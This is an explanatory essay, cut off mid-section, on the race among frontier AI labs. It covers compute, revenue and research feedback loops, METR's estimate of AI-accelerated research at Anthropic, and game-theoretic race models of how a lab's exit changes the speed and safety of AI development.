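# The race among AI companies, and whether a legal setback to one of them would change the pace of AI development

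## What does it mean to say that AI companies are racing?

A small group of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, builds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their main products are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text, code and images to write, reason, program and operate other software. People who follow the industry, and many who work in it, describe the competition among these companies as a race. Many of them also think that if a court, a government or an internal quarrel stopped one company, the others would advance AI at about the same speed. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "race", "stopped" and "speed" mean.

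In the AI industry, a lab is a company that trains models at the frontier, which is the most capable AI that exists at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. A frontier model can exist for months before anything like it goes on sale. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but kept it from general release because it was so good at finding security holes in software. Ordinary customers first got a model of that class, with added safeguards, in June.

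### The labs and what they need

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, began as a non-profit in 2015 and started the current boom by releasing the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions, access to its models for use in other companies' software, and a coding agent, which is a model that carries out programming tasks over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in January 2021 after disagreements over safety, sells similar products under the name Claude, mainly to businesses. Google DeepMind, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models. SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 as xAI, has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026 and took the name SpaceXSI in October. It makes the Grok models and rents out computing capacity at Colossus,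 its data centre in Memphis, to customers including Anthropic.

The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu. They are best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. China is level with the United States or ahead of it by number of releases. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. A list that long includes many models well short of the best, so it shows how many organisations can work near the frontier but not which of them leads.

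A lab needs compute, researchers, data and money to make a frontier model. Compute means chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. The amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months over the era of deep learning, the family of methods behind all these systems, and a few companies control parts of the supply. Akimitsu measures this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust agencies use and which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, roughly what nine equal firms would score. The packaging step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip scores 8,100, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 percent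 of it, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Electricity is scarce for a different reason. A new American generator typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid. The labs therefore compete for customers while also queuing for the same few suppliers.

There are few AI researchers, and they move between companies. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026 and Anthropic about 5,300, which are small numbers for companies of their value. Former OpenAI employees helped start Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Labs get their data from the web, books and, increasingly, work they commission or generate, and they have been sued over some of it.

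The companies also need money to race. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017. Anthropic's commitments to buy compute came to roughly $800 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing the company had to publish before selling shares to the public. The filing put Anthropic's cash in hand at $131 billion. The commitments are about six times that, so the company has to get the rest from sales and from investors, who want to see better models.

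### How a race differs from ordinary competition

Companies are racing, rather than just competing, when the one ahead gains something that helps it stay ahead or that later arrivals cannot get. Each company then has a reason to go faster than it otherwise would, even if customers would be content to wait. Airlines compete, but an airline that opens a route a month after its rival loses little more than a month of ticket sales.

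Being ahead helps an AI lab raise capital and build better models. When Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, before OpenAI had done so, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) judged that whichever lab reached the stock market first would have an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent. Anthropic went first, selling about $81 billion of shares in November, while OpenAI postponed its own sale until 2027. AI systems can also help build their successors, so the lab with the best model has the best help in building the next one. This process is known as recursive self-improvement once AI does the research with little human help. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve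 it.

The size of the prize for first place is open to dispute. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likens AI development to a "winner-take-all" contest, in which the first to reach key capabilities collects a disproportionate share of the rewards. The market in 2026 does not look like that yet. In Akimitsu's usage figures, the largest provider held 19 percent on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. OpenRouter is a single platform, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, so the true distribution may be more lopsided. Still, first place seems hard to keep. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in "pole position" but cautioned that the lead could be fleeting, since Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own build-out. Someone who holds the winner-take-all view can answer that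 the prize is still to come and will go to whichever lab first automates AI research. In that case, today's market shares are a poor guide to how hard the labs will compete for it.

The other mark of a race in AI is that some of the danger of haste falls on people outside it. Grey and Segerie describe the mechanism. Suppose two labs each spend six months testing a model before release. One cuts its testing to three months to get ahead, and the other does the same to keep up. They end up in the same order as before, with half the testing, and each may well have preferred the original arrangement. If an undertested model then helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers most of the harm. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".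 The company also disclosed that it could not buy insurance to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI-related event, which leaves the public carrying that risk.

Companies can compete hard without neglecting safety. Drug companies also race one another to market, but Grey and Segerie point out that they rarely do it by skimping on safety. A regulator must approve a drug before anyone can sell it, injured patients can sue, and doctors avoid medicines with a bad record, so cutting trials short hurts the company. AI companies faced few of these checks when Grey and Segerie wrote in September 2025.

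A company can also race without being reckless. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its stockholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A board that takes this duty seriously can still decide that if the company fell behind, it would lose whatever influence it hopes to use well. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry, as one would expect of a company that sees itself as caught in a race.

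### Three things people mean by "the pace of AI"

A lead is the time by which one lab's best model precedes an equally capable model from another lab. This gap between two companies is different from the pace of AI as a whole. People use "the pace of AI" to mean at least three different quantities, and an event can change one without changing the others.

People who discuss the pace of AI development may mean the date when the frontier, the most capable AI at a given time, reaches a particular ability, such as running a research project for a month unaided. They may mean how much the frontier improves in a year. Or they may mean how fast AI changes the economy, through work that people stop doing or medicines that reach patients.

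A one-time delay is easy to confuse with a slower rate of progress because both make AI arrive later. Suppose one capability is due in 9 months and another in 36. If all frontier work stops for two months and then resumes at the same pace, they arrive after 11 and 38 months. Both are two months late, as is everything after them. If work continues but the rate of progress permanently falls by a tenth, they arrive after 10 and 40 months. The first is one month late and the second is four months late, and the delay keeps growing for later capabilities. A small, lasting slowdown can therefore delay AI more in the long run than a conspicuous pause, even if nobody notices the slowdown at the time.

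Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and closes tomorrow, and no other lab changes what it is doing. The company's own work stops permanently, but the next capability it would have reached arrives about three months late, when the runner-up gets there. After that, the frontier advances at the runner-up's rate, which might be lower than the old leader's, the same, or higher.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI a transformative technology. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast the economy and society are transformed. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still pass through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients.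 They consider it useful to ask whether trials can safely become faster, and they criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who treat the obstacles as fixed. Two of the three made the underlying argument earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It compared AI with electricity and the internet and held that adoption in safety-critical uses lags decades behind invention.

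The medical case is persuasive, but it is an illustration, not a measurement. The three are now setting up a research programme that will, in part, measure such effects. Other sectors seem to be adopting AI faster. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing, and customers buying at that rate are not waiting decades. But Kapoor and colleagues have in mind reorganising a hospital around a tool, which is a much bigger change than buying one.

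If they are right, a delay of a few months at the frontier might barely affect the wider economy, where many organisations have yet to absorb the models they can already buy. Conversely, a court order that took a popular product off the market would slow its users at once, even if the lab's researchers carried on as before.

### Setbacks, and two views of what they do

A setback is an event that slows, weakens or removes one lab, and it can come from a lawsuit. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) reported 142 American cases over the use of copyrighted works to train generative AI by September 2026. He is not a neutral observer, since he is a lawyer who began the first of these cases and represents plaintiffs in eight. Such a case can end in a payment or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5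 billion over pirated books. These suits are about the material used to train the models, so even losing one gives a lab little reason to test for longer before a release.

Regulators are a second source of setbacks, and they can act faster than courts. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended all access to its two newest models because of the US government's national security concerns, and general access returned on 1 July. Setbacks can also come from inside a company, when leaders are dismissed or founders leave. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back five days later. At xAI, all eleven researchers who had founded the company with Musk had left by the end of March 2026.

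One view is that if a setback hit one lab, the others would carry on almost unchanged. The demand for AI, the chips, the investors and most of the researchers would remain, and the researchers could work elsewhere. About a dozen providers already share the market, and if the leader fell behind, its rivals would have a chance at first place and a strong incentive to take it. People who hold this view can accept that a setback may ruin the company it hits, but they expect it to delay advances at the frontier only a little at worst, with progress then continuing at its former rate.

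The opposing view is that a blow to a leading lab would spread to other companies, because their finances are closely connected. Anthropic pays rent to SpaceXAI and gets chips from Google. Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia were among the companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Other companies are counting on the $800 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend on compute, and some are building data centres because they expect that income. If Anthropic could not pay, lenders might examine every similar promise more closely. Rivals might also slow down once they had one fewer competitor to fear.

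A legal setback for one lab could become a limit on all of them, because labs train their models in broadly similar ways on broadly similar material. If a court ruled that one lab broke the law by training on copyrighted books, plaintiffs in the other cases could cite that ruling against the other labs. If higher courts upheld it, the same rule would bind every lab at once.

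## How does selling AI products speed up AI development?

A lab that sells its models can spend the revenue on compute and researchers to build better ones. Better models bring more sales, and growing sales attract investors, whose money also helps pay for the next model. People who argue that AI development now drives itself usually mean this revenue loop, and many of them add a research loop, in which AI models do part of the work of building their successors. Their argument depends on every step working, and some steps work much better than others.

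### From better models to sales

Customers spend far more on new models than on old ones. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*). The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. It has 11,900 business customers that each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

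The growth surprised Anthropic too. The company had aimed to reach $30 billion in annualised revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue multiplied up to a full year) by the end of 2026. It got there eight months early, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (April 2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz takes from Bloomberg's reporting, comes to about $67 billion annualised.

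OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. This figure is not quite comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's. That would make OpenAI's about $10 billion for the quarter, or $40 billion a year when multiplied by four.

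A good model seems to raise a company's sales quickly, but it can do so partly by taking them from a competitor, and the effect may last only weeks. OpenAI's annualised revenue provides rough evidence of this. The data vendor TickerTrends (2026) estimates that it rose 13.4 percent in the four weeks to 24 September, during which the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, but only 1.9 percent in the nearly eight weeks after that. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several of its Opus models and partly to how impressive Astra was.

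### From sales to investment

Investors rewarded Anthropic's growth. The company raised $65 billion in May 2026, and in November it sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. That price was above the $70 to $78 range the company had given beforehand (Ingram, 2026, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*). By 4 December the shares were trading 45 percent higher still.

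OpenAI, by contrast, struggled to raise money when its sales stalled. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November, Huxiu reported. Forlini suggests the slower growth as one possible reason. Investors could also consider Anthropic's shares instead, so OpenAI's trouble does not mean they had lost interest in AI.

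### From investment to compute

Labs commit to buying compute years before they know what they will sell. Mowshowitz's figure of $800 billion for Anthropic's commitments is the highest of several estimates, which vary because they include different things. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Tully adds up seven contracts and gets $630 billion, 70 percent of which Anthropic cannot cancel. OpenAI has claimed commitments of $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts of capacity, with no timeline. It had 1.9 gigawatts in use at the end of 2025.

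Those OpenAI figures come from *How will OpenAI compete?*, a February 2026 essay by the technology analyst Benedict Evans. He also reports that the four largest cloud companies, which build much of the capacity that labs rent, spent about $400 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and had announced at least $650 billion for 2026.

Money buys less compute when many labs want it at the same time. Rents for Nvidia's four-year-old H100 chips had been falling, but in the spring of 2026 they began to soar because there was enough demand to fill every available chip, old or new, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), part of a Second Thoughts newsletter series on the state of AI. Until factories produce more chips, a lab that raises another $10 billion will partly drive up prices and partly take capacity that another lab would have rented, so the money will speed up its own research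 more than the field's.

### From compute to better models

Spending most often disappoints here. Second Thoughts judged that spring that only five companies could afford a frontier model and that three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, were not getting success for their money. Google had invented key techniques behind modern AI and had almost as many AI chips as Microsoft and Amazon combined, yet fewer than one percent of the programmers in one informal survey preferred its Gemini model for coding. The judgment about Google already needs revising, because its Neon model has been popular since late November and is gaining customers. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google could afford several disappointing years because it makes its profits from other businesses.

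Some of the improvement comes from using compute more efficiently. Second Thoughts estimates that the major American labs cut the cost of a given level of ability by a factor of ten each year. A lab therefore gets much more out of a chip than it did a year earlier, but so do its competitors once they learn the same methods.

### When AI does the research

In the research loop, a lab's models write code, run experiments and analyse results for its own researchers. The most detailed outside evidence on this loop is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems and their risks. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is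 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work.

METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. It estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that the rate had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

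METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The models still could not, on their own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on how much of the change AI caused. The published scores also come mainly from tasks with clear answers, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it is unclear how well they predict more complex work.

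Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these models also make it hard to argue that there was only a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after. The released models alone could support that reading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

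Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Models improve because labs train them with more compute and because researchers find methods that use compute more efficiently. If each source had supplied half of past progress and compute kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

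Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally and compute does not increase, labour has to grow with the square of the speed-up, so two to three times as many discoveries would take four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra's rough final figure is ten times as much labour. She describes this as every Anthropic researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar, twelvefold gain, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. The equal weighting of labour and compute is also an assumption.

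If Cotra is roughly right, ten times the labour has produced only about twice the progress. Adding more labour would bring similarly limited gains unless Anthropic also had more chips to test ideas on. Chips cost money, so Anthropic's research still depends on customers and investors.

### When a loop grows and when it fades

A small example shows how a feedback loop can exist and still weaken with each round. Suppose a lab spends a fixed 60 percent of its revenue on research. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent about that share, $9.7 billion, on research computing in the first half of 2026. Because the share is fixed, every 1 percent of extra revenue brings 1 percent of extra research spending. Research has diminishing returns, so suppose 1 percent more spending makes the models 0.5 percent better, which means the lab has to quadruple its research budget to double their quality. Finally,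 suppose each 1 percent of extra quality raises sales by 1.6 percent, since even a slightly better model can win customers from every rival.

Multiplying the three links gives 1 × 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, so if revenue grows by a factor of *g* in one year, it grows by a factor of *g* to the power 0.8 in the next. If each 1 percent improvement in quality instead brings 2.4 percent more sales, the product is 1.2. Both versions below begin with a lab whose revenue doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion.

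| Year | Revenue if the product is 0.8 ($ billion) | Revenue if the product is 1.2 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 35 | 46 |
| 3 | 54 | 125 |
| 4 | 77 | 413 |

With a product of 0.8, the lab is still growing quickly in the fourth year, by 43 percent, but growth slows each year and revenue levels off at about $320 billion. With a product of 1.2, growth accelerates until it hits a limit not included in the example, such as a shortage of chips or customers.

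The share reinvested does not affect which of these happens, so a lab that steadily reinvested 30 percent instead of 60 percent would show the same pattern. Raising the share or adding money from investors increases research spending once, but if the product is below 1, the effect fades. To keep growth from slowing, investors would have to keep adding money faster than sales grew.

Growth can accelerate if better models also make AI research more productive. Suppose models that are 1 percent better make each dollar of research 0.3 percent more productive, after allowing for the harder problems that remain. Adding this 0.3 to the original 0.8 gives 1.1, and growth accelerates when the total is above 1. AI can therefore speed up growth without replacing researchers, as long as it adds more than 0.2.

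Nobody knows the real values, and the revenue history doesn't settle whether the product is above 1. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). That acceleration suggests a product above 1, but Todd also explains that OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The total accelerated because Anthropic became a larger part of it, which didn't require either company to speed up. Anthropic's growth then slowed from nearly 150 percent in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, to 45 percent in the third. Either a product below 1 or a few months of unpopular models would produce a slowdown like that.

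### Whether the loop pays for itself

Anthropic came close to funding itself in the first half of 2026. Its official accounts show a loss of $80 billion, but most of that came from a change in the value of notes that convert into shares. Tully calculates that it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion excluding this change and some other non-cash items, and it had $3.45 billion of cash left after investment. It earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, up from 69 cents in the last quarter of 2025.

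OpenAI is much further from supporting itself. Landymore reported that the company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. But a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last about three years at that rate. OpenAI could therefore keep its research going long after its sales stopped growing.

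Anthropic's accounts understate how much outside capital its research uses. It spent only $482 million on its own buildings and equipment in those six months, because suppliers such as Amazon and Microsoft had bought the chips and rented them out. Anthropic has now begun buying chips for some sites itself, which will put more of the cost on its own balance sheet.

Suppliers also invest in the labs that buy from them. The holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares are mainly "strategic business partners", according to its filing. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends the money renting that company's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales and owns part of the lab, but no outside customer has yet paid for anything. Evans mentions such "circular revenue" among the ways OpenAI has financed its plans. The supplier has helped a good customer start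 early if demand for AI arrives, but otherwise it has a poor investment and a half-empty data centre. Either way, the lab gets its compute before its sales could have paid for it.

Demand for Anthropic's products is real. About $13.1 billion of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to how much they use, but most of them can use less, or leave, with little or no notice. According to Kahn, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June 2026, a small fraction of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Anthropic now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

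AI companies will find it hard to keep their customers. Several executives told Axios in April that their technology departments were avoiding long commitments to any one model so they could switch suppliers. Evans argues that this is a lasting weakness. Windows became hard to leave because developers wrote programs for the system with the most users, and users chose the system with the most programs. Evans finds no such effect in AI, where about half a dozen organisations had similarly capable models and overtook one another every few weeks. People who use an application built on one of these models rarely know or care which one it is. OpenAI's finance chief had published a diagram showing spending on compute and revenue driving each other upwards, and Evans replied that "a 1:1 relationship between capex and revenue is not a flywheel". He meant that a company that must double its spending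 on buildings and equipment (capex) to double its sales has gained no advantage over rivals that can spend as much.

A loop can speed up research without lock-in, which Evans is right to say is lacking. If customers leave as soon as a rival's model is better, each lab has to keep spending on research just to hold its sales. Falling prices add to this pressure. When a given level of ability costs a tenth as much a year later, last year's model soon earns little, and Anthropic's filing lists having to cut prices as a risk. Customers' total spending stays up because they move to newer models and use them for much longer tasks.

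Sales of AI products can stall suddenly, as OpenAI's recently did. Its annualised revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its internal target, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini summarises. In October, OpenAI had expected to end the year at $70 billion or more. Its share of spending on models that businesses build into their own software fell from 23.9 percent around the release of GPT-6 to 5.9 percent after the release of GPT-6.2, according to Huxiu.

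Sales seem to have flattened because the lift from GPT-6 wore off and nothing replaced it. The *Journal*'s sources blamed GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked, but it can explain only part of the problem, because sales had already been flat for about six weeks when OpenAI released it on 17 November. OpenAI points to its growing advertising and cybersecurity businesses, and says that annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. Advertising brings in about $3 billion a year, or 6 percent of the total, so it cannot yet make up the shortfall. The leaked figures come from unnamed people and follow no accounting standard, though TickerTrends' separate estimates show the same slowdown at a somewhat higher level of revenue.

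### One company's loop or the whole field's

How much a stall at OpenAI would slow AI development depends on how much of the feedback loop between sales and better models lies inside one company. A lab's sales, staff and internal models may make it improve faster than anyone else could with the same money, in which case the other labs could not quickly replace it. But if progress comes mostly from chips, investors and knowledge that every lab draws on, the others can keep going without it.

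Customers can switch easily between AI labs, which worries Evans on OpenAI's behalf but helps AI development continue if a lab closes. Suppose a lab with $60 billion in annual revenue closes, and its customers take 80 percent of their spending to rivals. If every lab spends 60 percent of its revenue on research, the closed lab's $36 billion research budget disappears, but its rivals' budgets grow by $28.8 billion. The field loses $7.2 billion in research spending, and some of the closed lab's work duplicated work elsewhere. If customers could not switch easily, the loss would be much larger.

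Investors can redirect their money as well. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant lab would worry them more than several competing ones. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, expanded its cloud customers' access to OpenAI's models in April. Chip factories would keep making chips, and because demand exceeds supply, other labs would want the computing capacity that a lab had rented before it shut down. All of this assumes that investors would still believe in the industry after the closure.

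Second Thoughts gives more weight to individual companies. In its account, OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead because early success brought them customers, investment and talented staff, which helped them succeed further. Meta and xAI did not catch up despite having plenty of money and chips. Chinese labs appear to train partly on the output of American models and to concentrate on methods that have already worked for American labs, so their progress might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, according to Second Thoughts. The leading American labs now publish little of their research, so other labs must work out much of it themselves.

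Evans compares the AI industry to the airliner and advanced chip industries, where each generation cost more to develop until only one or two manufacturers could afford to continue. If AI goes the same way, fewer companies will be using sales revenue to develop new models, and each one that closes will remove a larger share of the field's research.

The research loop is more specific to one company than any other part of this process. In the spring, only Anthropic's engineers could use Claude Mythos for general work, while engineers at Google preferred an older Claude model to their own company's tools. Anthropic's reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment also implies that it knows things about speeding up research that its rivals do not. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google have doubled their pace in the same way, losing Anthropic would delay the field by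 about the length of Anthropic's lead. If they have not, the frontier would also advance more slowly afterwards, until another lab built an equally good research loop.

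## What do models of races predict when one company slows down or drops out?

The earlier estimate of how much a lab's closure would set back the field assumed that its rivals would not change their behaviour. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, expresses the same intuition: each company can slow its own pace, but "None can slow the others."

In formal models of races, each lab chooses how fast to go based on what the others are doing. The modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab could gain by changing only its own. If one lab leaves, the equilibrium changes. Some models predict that the remaining labs would then go faster, and others predict that they would go slower.

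### Fewer teams, more caution

The earliest of these models, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), covers safety but not timing. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

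If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*) or 1, whichever is smaller. When µ and *e* are both 1, three teams each choose a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. Two teams each choose one half, and the chance is 50 percent. If every team knows every other's capability, the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent for three teams and 67 percent for two, because a leader who sees a close second cuts precautions to stay ahead. However, extra teams can make disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than haste, because the winner will probably be a strong team that didn't need to cut precautions.

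A lab's exit would therefore usually make the remaining labs more careful. Whether AI would also arrive later depends on how much time the extra care takes, which Armstrong and colleagues do not model.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises total speed, because each firm moves some of its share from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They may as well try to win because a catastrophe would hit them whether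 or not they took part, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers teach.

The result on splitting implies that if rivals absorbed a failed lab, total speed would fall even though the field had lost no resources, because the same staff and chips would be divided among fewer firms. If the staff and chips left the field altogether, AI would arrive later still, because in this model fewer resources per firm always mean a later arrival. Both conclusions are inferences from a comparison between markets of different sizes.

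According to the UChicago Harris summary, if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. A court order might work as such a commitment, since the company can't back out of it. But the order would have to restrict the pace of research, which an order to pay damages does not do.

### How fast each lab chooses to go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the argument in months. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models several labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a constant share *x* of its compute for research on stronger models, a fixed 5 percent for safety research, and the rest to serve customers.

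With a larger *x*, the lab finishes earlier, at month *T*(*x*), but in the baseline the danger is also greater. Safety knowledge builds up with time, so a lab that hurries reaches each level of capability knowing less about how to control it. A slow lab spends more months exposed to each risky model, but its extra knowledge reduces the danger by more than the longer exposure adds. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard *H*(*x*), the sum of the monthly hazards up to the finish. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*(*x*)).

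Lab *n* chooses its research share to maximise

Uₙ = exp(−ΣH(xₘ)/N) × exp(−rT(xₙ)) × (Πpₙ + B)

where the sum runs over all *N* labs. Reading from the left, the lab multiplies the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, a discount for arriving later, and the value it then expects to hold. Every lab gets *B* if there is no catastrophe. One of them also wins Π, the prize for commercial leadership, and lab *n* wins it with probability

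pₙ = exp(−κT(xₙ)) / Σexp(−κT(xₘ))

Economists call this a logit contest. Each lab's chance of winning depends only on the differences between arrival dates, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. In Gan's baseline, a lab that finishes a year before two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, so finishing first helps a lot but doesn't guarantee a win.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
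|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| x | Share of compute spent on capability research | 50 percent when racing |
| T(x) | Month in which a lab finishes | 18 |
| H(x) | Cumulative hazard | 1.39, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe |
| r | Discount rate | 0.25 percent a month |
| B | Value of a lab that survives without the prize | 1 unit |
| Π | Prize for commercial leadership | 3 units |
| π | Prize as a share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |
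| κ | How strongly a head start improves the odds | 0.075 a month |
| V | Cumulative hazard removed by one more month of delay | 8.3 percent when racing |

Suppose three labs are level and one considers finishing a month sooner. It gains *r*, or 0.25 percent, from waiting less. Its better odds are worth another κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.5 percent. The month it saves would also have removed hazard *V* from its own work, which makes up one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so hurrying costs it *V*/*N*. The lab keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gain. Setting the two equal and multiplying by *N* gives

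V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Gan calls this rate a hurdle because a lab will delay another month only if doing so removes at least that much hazard.

If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, the labs together no longer gain by rushing, because one of them wins the prize whatever their common speed. They also take into account all the hazard they create. The condition becomes V = r, and the labs would accept a month of delay for a safety gain one thirty-third as large as the one they require when racing.

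### When one of three labs slows or leaves

Gan's results for different numbers of labs look dramatic.

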